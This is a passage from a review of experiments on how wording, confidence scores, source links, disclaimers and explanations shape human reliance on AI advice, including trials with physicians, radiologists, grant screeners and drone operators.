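Readers respond strongly to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by many different phrases. They relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is surprisingly large. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

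These were isolated phrases in a simulated trivia task. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested expressions of doubt in fuller responses. The researchers asked 404 people to answer medical questions, with or without help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. First-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it and more accurate in their own answers. From an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the gain in accuracy to less overreliance, though people still accepted some wrong answers.

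Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person doubt works better, because the difference between the two results could be due to chance. A hospital might also want to avoid "I", which could encourage doctors to treat the system as a colleague.

Which answers come with an expression of doubt probably matters more than the grammar of that expression. A doctor can use "I'm not sure" to decide which answers to check if it precedes only those to which the model assigns a low probability, but not if it precedes every answer as a general disclaimer.

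### Why a calibrated score is not enough

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system recommends amoxicillin for two patients and labels both recommendations "80% confident". If its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that both recommendations are right, a 4% chance that both are wrong, and a 32% chance that exactly one is wrong. When exactly one is wrong, the doctor needs to know which patient is at risk, but the scores are identical, so using them to choose is no better than tossing a coin. The doctor could identify the patient from the clinic letter about penicillin, but the score doesn't show what the letter says.

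Confidence scores are more useful when they vary. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations and labels 100 of them "95%" and 100 "65%". If it is perfectly calibrated, 5 in the first group and 35 in the second are wrong. A doctor with time to check only half should choose the second group, which contains 35 of the 40 errors. Counting ties as half, the AUC of these scores is 0.73. A system that labelled all 200 "80%" would be equally well calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5.

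Even with varied scores, the second group contains 65 correct recommendations and 35 wrong ones with the same label, so the doctor needs other information to tell them apart. Rejecting the whole group would avoid 35 errors but discard 65 correct recommendations.

People respond to numerical confidence scores. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan applications or job candidates. The participants received advice from a conventional prediction program, not a language model, with a high or low confidence score and one of two kinds of explanation. When the advice was correct, a high score almost tripled the odds that people followed it. When the explanation summarised how the program worked in general, the regression results imply that people followed correct advice about 73% of the time with a high score and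 49% with a low one.

This is evidence that scores influence people, but it doesn't show that they improve oversight. The researchers balanced right and wrong advice across the score levels, so advice with a high score was no more likely to be right in these cases. Their analysis of wrong advice covers 133 decisions, all with low scores, so it can't show how often a high score leads people to accept an error, which is the main risk of displaying scores.

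### Links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. In 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first response was wrong, participants still ended up agreeing with it. Their confidence in those wrong answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with a right one.

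The participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19. Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants reached a right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One person accepted ChatGPT's calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from a source that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

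Sixteen people are too few to measure an effect, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment with 308. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw responses from an invented system called Theta, which was right on half of the questions. Its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

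Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Good oversight requires this second pattern, which very few designs have produced. Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so people who are more satisfied with an answer are not necessarily better at checking it.

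The questions were unusual in that people in a pilot, answering from their own knowledge, got each one right less than half of the time. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people would have guessed anyway, so some of the agreement with them was probably coincidence. The comparison between displays is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the displays to the questions at random. Each question could also be answered with a single fact that people could check on a linked page, and links should help most with claims of this kind.

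A link helps readers who open it, but it can also reassure those who don't. In the 2024 experiment on doubt, participants rarely clicked on the sources. The links may also be poor. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which search tools based on language models often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. A doctor who sees a link after "no known allergies" might assume that the linked document confirms it, when the link leads only to the typed notes and the allergy is recorded in a scanned letter.

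### Contradictions and explanations of doubt

One of the 16 participants read in ChatGPT's output that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, and also that both cities had hosted them twice. Contradictions like this made people suspicious, and they often investigated further.

Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers also contained contradictions. People accepted these answers less often than wrong answers with either a consistent explanation or none. The contradictions are realistic because the researchers did not plant them, but this also weakens the evidence, since they occurred on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. A more capable model might also contradict itself less often while still making mistakes, so readers would have this cue less often.

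A system could instead point out conflicts deliberately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining why an automated fact-checker is uncertain, as well as on explaining its verdicts. For a doctor checking a patient's allergies, an explanation of the verdict might read "No known allergies, because the typed notes list none". An explanation of the uncertainty might read "The typed notes list no allergies, but a clinic letter from 2019 mentions a reaction to penicillin", which would direct the doctor to the letter.

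Explaining doubt works only if the system has found the conflict. A system that never read the letter can't mention it, although it could report that it left two scanned documents unread. Sun also warns that a readable, persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process, and this can also be true of an explanation of doubt. A standard caveat about incomplete records would sound cautious whether or not anything was missing.

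### Making people think first

A system that uses cognitive forcing can delay its advice, show it only on request, or ask for the person's own answer first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that such designs could reduce overreliance on AI advice. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe two drawbacks, a risk of underreliance and extra mental effort.

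*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six aids for people using AI advice in a diabetes meal-planning task with 108 participants. Participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing it again with one of the aids. The aids were a written explanation, a visual explanation, a display of the AI's and the person's confidence, a request that the person state their confidence, questions from the AI that prompted reflection, and a chart of past performance.

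Asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice did not protect them very well from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, participants who had started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42%). By contrast, in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people kept their own right answer against wrong advice 80% of the time.

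The abstract and the results section disagree about which of the six aids worked. According to the abstract, confidence levels, written explanations and performance charts significantly improved accuracy. In the results section, the gain is significant for confidence levels (p = 0.004) but borderline for performance charts (p = 0.092). Visual explanations appear there twice, once with a significant gain (p = 0.018) and once without one (p = 0.673). The second figure may belong to written explanations, in which case the abstract is wrong about them. Only confidence levels have a significant benefit in both sections. The reflective questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), and Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions demanded too much effort.

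Even the result for confidence levels needs caution. Only 18 people used each aid, and a significant gain in one group doesn't show that that group improved more than another. Participants also always received the aid on their third attempt, so some may have improved because they looked at the question again.

A system could interrupt people only when they seem to need it. Liu and colleagues put plausible errors into a chatbot's responses and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who let more errors through tended to skip the instructions at the start and copy whole passages. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the error. People who caught more errors read the task carefully and edited what they pasted.

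These are correlations, so they don't show that a pause triggered by copying would prevent errors. But a targeted pause would at least avoid delaying careful users. On the cargo ship, it might appear when the officer confirms a course within two seconds of receiving the advice, if there is still time to look outside.

### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three additions to GPT-4o's advice in an experiment with 400 people. The ordinary advice already contained an answer and an explanation. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Every group answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again.

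The first addition was a disclaimer at the end of every response, reminding people to verify the information because the model might lack context. The second highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability, in pink if it was below about 61% (a log probability of −0.5) and in red if it was below about 37% (a log probability of −1). The third hid the answer, by arguing for an option without naming it on the logic questions and by leaving out the last step of the calculation on the jars.

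The figures for the logic questions cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The d′ and c values come from applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

| Display | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
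| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

All three additions led people to adopt wrong advice less often. With highlighting, people also adopted correct advice less often, by 14 percentage points, so most of the change looks like added caution. Neither that drop (p = 0.1) nor the smaller one with hidden answers was statistically significant.

The disclaimer did best on the measure Bo and colleagues used to judge the displays, the adoption rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice. It was the only display that raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence. The p-values appear to be one-sided, since two identical rates elsewhere in the results have a p-value of 0.5, and a two-sided test would roughly double 0.04 to 0.08. The increase in the adoption of right advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2), and final accuracy did not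 differ significantly between any of the displays.

If the result is real, it contradicts the prediction that a blanket warning only makes people more cautious. The theory of checking costs could explain the result. A warning raises p, so more people decide to check. On a logic question, they can check by rereading the passage, which can reveal errors that the warning doesn't identify. In the jar task, many of the beans were hidden, so people had much less to check, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio.

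Hiding the answer had a different effect on the jars. Researchers measure reliance on an estimate by the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 300, reads advice of 700 and settles on 500 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, hiding the answer reduced reliance on helpful advice from 91% to 67% and on unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. d′ was 0.30 with the answer shown and 0.26 with it hidden. People relied less on both kinds of advice and became no better at telling them apart, perhaps because many didn't bother to finish the calculation.

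A more basic problem with highlighting is that a model may assign a low probability to a word because several synonyms would do equally well. In "Start amoxicillin, no known allergies", the display might colour "Start" because "Prescribe" and "Give" were also likely, and leave "no known allergies" plain, so a doctor would check the wrong part of the sentence.

The disclaimer added little time, but highlighting and hidden answers slowed people down significantly. On the jars, the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first answer was nearly twice as high with hidden answers as with ordinary advice. Participants rated all three additions as less helpful than ordinary advice, and highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and left people less confident. On the logic questions, across all the displays, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or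 wrongly rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice (p = 0.02).

The disclaimer is attractive because it is easy to add, but each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

### Better discrimination or more caution

Links to sources have the best evidence for helping people tell right advice from wrong, because they increased acceptance of right advice and reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Wording matched to the model's probability also helped readers tell the two apart, though only in a simulation, and the disclaimer may have helped on the logic questions. Hiding the answers in the jar task made people more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong, and two-sided explanations also seem to have worked mainly by making people more cautious.

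A display could combine the two most promising designs by using the model's probability to choose which claims need attention, then putting the relevant document beside each of them. The doctor would see "allergies: none in typed notes, two scanned letters unread" with links to the letters. None of these experiments tested that combination.

| Design | Study | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost |
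|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer explanation | Steyvers and colleagues | Readers believe it more | Readers believe it more | More reading |
| Wording matched to the model's probability | Steyvers and colleagues | Readers separate it better from right advice | Readers separate it better from wrong advice | A second request to the model |
| First-person doubt | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Accepted less often, in an exploratory analysis | Unclear; agreement fell overall | Less confidence in the system |
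| High instead of low confidence score | Cau and Spano | Unclear | Accepted more often | People reject much right advice that has a low score |
| Links to sources | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Accepted less often | Accepted more often | Time to open and read them |
| Visible contradictions | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | Accepted less often | Unclear | Depends on the model contradicting itself |
| AI's and person's confidence shown together | Chen and colleagues | Unclear; accuracy rose overall | Unclear; accuracy rose overall | Little extra information to read |
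| Reflective questions from the AI | Chen and colleagues | No clear gain in accuracy | No clear gain in accuracy | More mental effort |
| Disclaimer, logic questions | Bo and colleagues | Adoption fell from 56% to 44% | 66% to 71%, not significant | Rated less helpful; may lose its effect |
| Highlighted words, logic questions | Bo and colleagues | Adoption fell from 56% to 38% | 66% to 52%, not significant | Slower; lower ratings on every question |
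| Hidden answer, logic questions | Bo and colleagues | Adoption fell from 56% to 37% | 66% to 58%, not significant | Slower; rated less helpful |
| Hidden answer, jars | Bo and colleagues | Reliance fell from 85% to 57% | Reliance fell from 91% to 67% | Nearly twice the relative time |

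## Trials with doctors and expert reviewers

Many of the lay participants could not solve the problems they were judging, so they had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Doctors and experienced reviewers know their subject and might recognise bad advice however it is presented. Researchers have tested how well this knowledge protects them from bad advice, and in a few trials have also varied what the professionals see.

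### Experience and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 81.3%, and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%.

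The advice was only a category and didn't come from a language model, so persuasive prose can't explain the effect. Human advice may have the same effect. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Omissions can mislead experts too. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to flag when they worked unaided, and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the doctor whose summary leaves out the penicillin letter is in a similar position.

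Physicians can also gain too little from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 American physicians to work through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the physicians may never have seen answers that good, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone. In a later trial of 92 physicians described by NEJM Clinician, however, those using GPT-4 did significantly better on five complex cases that also involved decisions about tests and treatment.

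### Training as a safeguard

One possible remedy is to teach doctors how language models fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what these models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

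The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each one, alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the participant's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

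Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The preprint gives a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. That is far better than the radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, but only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted it, they lost about 20 points on average, rather than 14.

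Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but their design can't separate the harm from wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. The comparison group received correct advice on all six vignettes, while the other group received wrong advice on three of them. If physicians with no advice would have diagnosed those three correctly 75% of the time, about half of the gap between the groups on those vignettes would come from the missing correct advice, and only the rest from the errors. A third group that received no advice on those vignettes would have separated the two effects.

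The trial also can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, also enrolled only trained participants. To measure the value of training, researchers would have to randomly assign some doctors to go without it, then show everyone flawed advice.

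The trial shows that awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for in overseers, is not enough to prevent it. The physicians had spent 20 hours on a course that included critical evaluation, and they did not have to open the advice, but errors planted in it still lowered their scores.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested a change to the display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with clinically significant errors in three. The trial's registry entry on Decentrialz required at least ten hours of prior training. One group saw the recommendations alone, and the other also saw a nudge with two parts:

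- An anchoring cue, shown first, reported ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy on standard medical datasets, to give physicians a realistic expectation of the system.
- A selective-attention cue appeared with each recommendation. It gave a numerical accuracy rating for that case and a traffic-light colour, such as red for low confidence. Both came from the mean of three language models from different families.

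Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the true effect could be anything from barely noticeable to very large.

This figure combines the flawed and the sound recommendations, so it can't show whether the nudge improved discrimination between them. It could come from a gain of about 15 points on the flawed vignettes and no change on the sound ones, or from a gain of 20 points on the flawed ones and a loss of 5 on the sound ones. The difference matters to a hospital because in practice far more than half of the recommendations are likely to be sound, so a loss on those could outweigh the gain.

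The two parts should also work differently. Like a blanket warning, the anchoring cue is the same for every case, so it can't identify a bad recommendation. It may have misled physicians here, because half of the recommendations were flawed and a benchmark score well above 50% would have overstated their reliability. The traffic light varies from case to case, so it can direct checking to the cases that need it. In the rule p × d × L > C, a red light for one patient raises p only for that patient. Since the same physicians saw both cues, we can't tell from the trial which one mattered.

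The traffic light adds a second opinion from three other models, so it changes more than how the advice is presented. The planted errors probably made that opinion look more useful than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers wrote them and the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Real errors are more likely to be shared, since different models often give the same answer, as Bolla and colleagues found. When the models agree on a wrong answer, the light will be green. It will also be green for amoxicillin if none of the three models was given the letter about penicillin. A green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking.

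### Three formats for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of explaining a diagnosis, which neither of Qazi's trials did. Its participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. They typed their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, and had no time limit.

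One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in different formats. One saw a short answer, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw a differential diagnosis, which listed five possibilities in order of likelihood and briefly justified each. The third saw a step-by-step explanation of the reasoning behind a single diagnosis. This format resembles a reasoning trace, but at under 200 words it is much shorter than the traces of current reasoning models.

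| | Short answer | List of five diagnoses | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for any of the five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0, not significant | 2.5, not significant | 12.2 (p = 0.001) |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
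| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues report separate rates for correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, "followed" means giving its first diagnosis.

The step-by-step explanation beat the short answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the list by 9.7 (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Their figures support this when the explanation is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the explanation as with the short answer, and the explanation's advantage came mainly from radiologists following more of the correct ones.

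The radiologists also seem not to have checked the explanations carefully. When GPT-4 reached a correct diagnosis through incorrect steps, they followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more than the 90.8% when the steps were correct. If they had checked each step, the incorrect ones should have made them more doubtful. They may instead have compared the diagnosis with the image and used the explanation only as a guide to what to look for, which would still be useful.

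The formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right, which complicates the comparison. The step-by-step prompt produced 16 correct diagnoses out of 20, and the short-answer prompt produced 15. One extra correct case can raise a group's accuracy by at most 5 points, so that difference can't explain the whole 7.2-point gap between the two groups, though the gap's confidence interval extends down to 0.3 points. The list put the correct diagnosis first in 13 cases, which could explain its entire deficit.

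When Spitzer and colleagues controlled statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did significantly better than both alternatives. When they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, its advantage disappeared. Accuracy in those cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the step-by-step explanation. These percentages fit a set of only eight cases, almost all of which GPT-4 probably got right, so no format had much chance to help radiologists catch mistakes. The advantage over the short answer was also not significant (p = 0.081) after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics.

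The clearest result is that the list worked poorly when its first entry was wrong. Doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early, and a list ought to encourage that. In three of the seven cases with a wrong first entry, the correct diagnosis was second, but radiologists still gave the first entry as their diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but not why they passed over the one in second place. They may have taken the ranking as a strong recommendation of the first entry.

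The list included reasons for each diagnosis but no arguments against the first, so it was not a two-sided explanation. A version that included the scan finding that would rule out the leading diagnosis might do better.

### Lay people and doctors looking at the same images

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study that compared lay people with primary care physicians. Both groups diagnosed skin lesions from photographs, with an AI prediction alone, with a written explanation from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions.

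The written explanation strengthened the effect of the advice on lay people, whether the advice was right or wrong. The explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other displays did, but lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone. It often made them more confident, including in wrong answers. The explanations tended to cite ambiguous features of the lesion and would have been hard for someone without medical training to dispute.

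The physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a written explanation. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but the explanation made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could be valuable in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can refer the patient to a specialist. A diagnostic accuracy score doesn't account for that option.

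The comparison suggests that expertise changes how an explanation affects its reader. A physician can check the photograph to see whether the lesion's border is irregular, while a lay reader has to trust the description. But the physicians' overall gains don't show how often they followed wrong predictions, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment could also read the images they were shown.

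### Screening health proposals

Expert reviewers often judge questions with no agreed right answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied such a task at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Its 228 screeners decided which of 48 real proposals for a global health challenge should advance to the next round. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind any failure. Screeners worked without AI, with only the recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these conditions, with randomly chosen proposals. Some criteria were objective, meaning a screener could settle them from facts in the application, and others required judgement.

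The published conclusions have changed since the first version. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that screeners with AI advice, with or without a narrative, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without it. On subjective criteria, screeners followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a narrative. On objective criteria, the narrative made no significant difference. The paper already warned that narratives could lead to uncritical acceptance, but some readers took the extra agreement as a benefit. Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary for executives, *The Future of Decision-Making*, called narrative AI "particularly effective" and said that the rationale added credibility.

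By 2025 the paper was titled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, and this version adds a comparison of decision quality. Both kinds of AI advice led to better screening than no AI, but narratives produced no improvement over bare recommendations, even though screeners complied with narratives more. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting a proposal. The persuasiveness of a narrative and its consistency across criteria drove the agreement. Lane and colleagues also report what they call concerning evidence that narratives may lead screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

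The 12 points of extra agreement appear in both versions. In 2024, readers could take them as an advantage because the main findings didn't show whether the extra agreement was justified. It looked much more like a drawback once it turned out to bring no gain in quality.

Overrides are the natural measure of oversight here, but they are hard to interpret. From records of mouse activity, Lane and colleagues found that screeners who clicked more while considering an objective reason to fail a proposal were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a narrative. These screeners may have been checking the reason, but they could also have already decided to disagree and been looking for support, as Lane and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper. More overrides are an improvement only if the overridden recommendations were wrong. Subjective criteria have no answer key, so the experiment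 can't yield an overreliance rate for them like the one for radiologists.

Seventy-two of the screeners counted as experts, and the effects were similar for them and for the other 156. Lane and colleagues classed people as experts if they were employees, financial sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve. Such people know the competition, but a sponsor doesn't necessarily know more about health projects than a community volunteer. The finding is therefore good evidence that familiarity with an organisation's process doesn't protect people from the influence of its software's narratives, but much weaker evidence about how a malaria specialist would respond to a proposal about malaria.

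### Images, judgement and workload

Written reasons seem to have helped the radiologists but only increased compliance among the screeners. Part of this contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in about 80% of cases, compared with no more than about 75% for those who saw the short answer. If Spitzer and colleagues had reported only agreement, their trial would also have seemed to show explanations increasing compliance. Following GPT-4 more often was a good strategy in that trial because the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

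The tasks also differ in how easily a reader can check a reason. A radiologist who reads that a lesion is ring-shaped can check the scan in seconds. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has improved screening for breast and bowel cancer more clearly than open-ended diagnosis. A marked region on an image is quick to inspect, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it agrees with the theory about the effort of checking and with the experiments in which lay people did best when an explanation's errors were easy to see.

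The tasks also differ in whether they have a correct answer. Each radiology case had one, so a mistaken explanation could conflict with something in the image, while a claim that a proposal lacks originality can't conflict with the application in the same way. The screening experiment provides some evidence within a single task that this matters, since the narratives increased agreement on subjective criteria but not on objective ones. Differences between professions can't explain that result, because the same screeners were using the same system.

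Workload may matter too, though neither study tested it. The radiology descriptions averaged 55 words, so a careful reader could read the whole case before GPT-4's explanation. A funding application takes much longer to read, and reviewers could read a fluent narrative rationale instead. If so, these rationales should do more harm as the original material gets longer. Researchers could test this by giving the same reviewers short and long versions of the same proposals. In this respect, the doctor with a long patient record is more like the screener than the radiologist, even though the question about penicillin has a correct answer.

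### Vignettes, planted errors and small samples

Planting errors ensures that participants see some, but it makes errors far more frequent than they should be in practice. Half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group were wrong. A wrong recommendation lowered those physicians' diagnostic accuracy on a case by an estimated 29 points. At that rate, a system that was wrong in 5% of cases would lower accuracy by about 1.4 points on average, or one to two diagnoses per hundred patients. The loss could be larger, because people tend to watch a reliable system less closely and may catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

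Planted errors also occur in different kinds of cases from real ones. A researcher can insert a mistake into a case that the model and most doctors would get right. A model's own mistakes are more likely in hard or unusual cases, where the doctor is also less certain. Trials with planted errors may therefore overstate how well professionals catch the mistakes models actually make. Spitzer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping GPT-4's own errors, but this left only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and the set of wrong cases differed between formats.

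The nudge trial had 72 physicians but only three flawed vignettes, so one unusually obvious or subtle error could change the result considerably. Recruiting more doctors would not solve this. Trials with fewer participants and many more cases would show more about which errors people catch. Dropouts are a further concern in the radiology trial, where 42 of the 156 people who consented did not finish.

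A vignette also gives the doctor the relevant information in a few paragraphs. The doctor doesn't have to find a scanned letter, interrupt a colleague or decide whether the next patient can wait, and a wrong answer harms no one. With a real patient, some doctors would be more careful, while others would have less time to be careful. Only studies in working clinics, such as those in Kenya, can show which effect is stronger.

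## Simulated missions with operators

Unlike the doctors in these trials, people who supervise drones or convoys sometimes have to decide within seconds. Researchers study their decisions with computer simulations in which an automated adviser occasionally makes mistakes. Most of these advisers used fixed displays or scripted messages, not a language model. The studies still provide evidence about the effects of presentation, because the researchers varied how much of the adviser's reasoning people could see while keeping the recommendation the same.

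### One mission, step by step

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Each participant completed eight missions with basic information about the plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with projected outcomes and uncertainty as well.

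Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with a similar task. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's rules in detail. The following mission uses those rules with invented numbers.

A drone and a boat are both available to search a stretch of coast. The screen shows each vehicle's scores for travel time, how easily others could detect it, and fuel, and lower scores are better. Travel time counts for 80% of the decision, so the faster vehicle is the right choice. The drone scores 12 for time and the boat 15, but a rain symbol on the drone's path adds 5 to its time score. That brings the drone to 17, so the operator should send the boat. The automated adviser, called the Recommender, does not account for the rain and offers the drone as plan A and the boat as plan B. The operator has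 up to 30 seconds to choose.

With low transparency, the operator sees the recommendation and a table in which travel time has the tallest row because it matters most. With high transparency, the table also marks the drone as better on time, and a bar graph shows the Recommender's scores, 12 for the drone (inside a green border) and 15 for the boat. If the calculation had included the rain, a rain symbol and "+5" would appear above the drone's bar, so an operator who compares the graph with the map can see that the rain was left out.

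The screen shows the map and the original scores at both levels, so an operator who accepts the drone has ignored available evidence, which a test of automation bias requires. The researchers also put harmless mistakes into 10% of the missions where the Recommender was right, so operators who spot an error have to work out whether it changes the answer rather than just switch to plan B.

### Accepting good advice and catching errors

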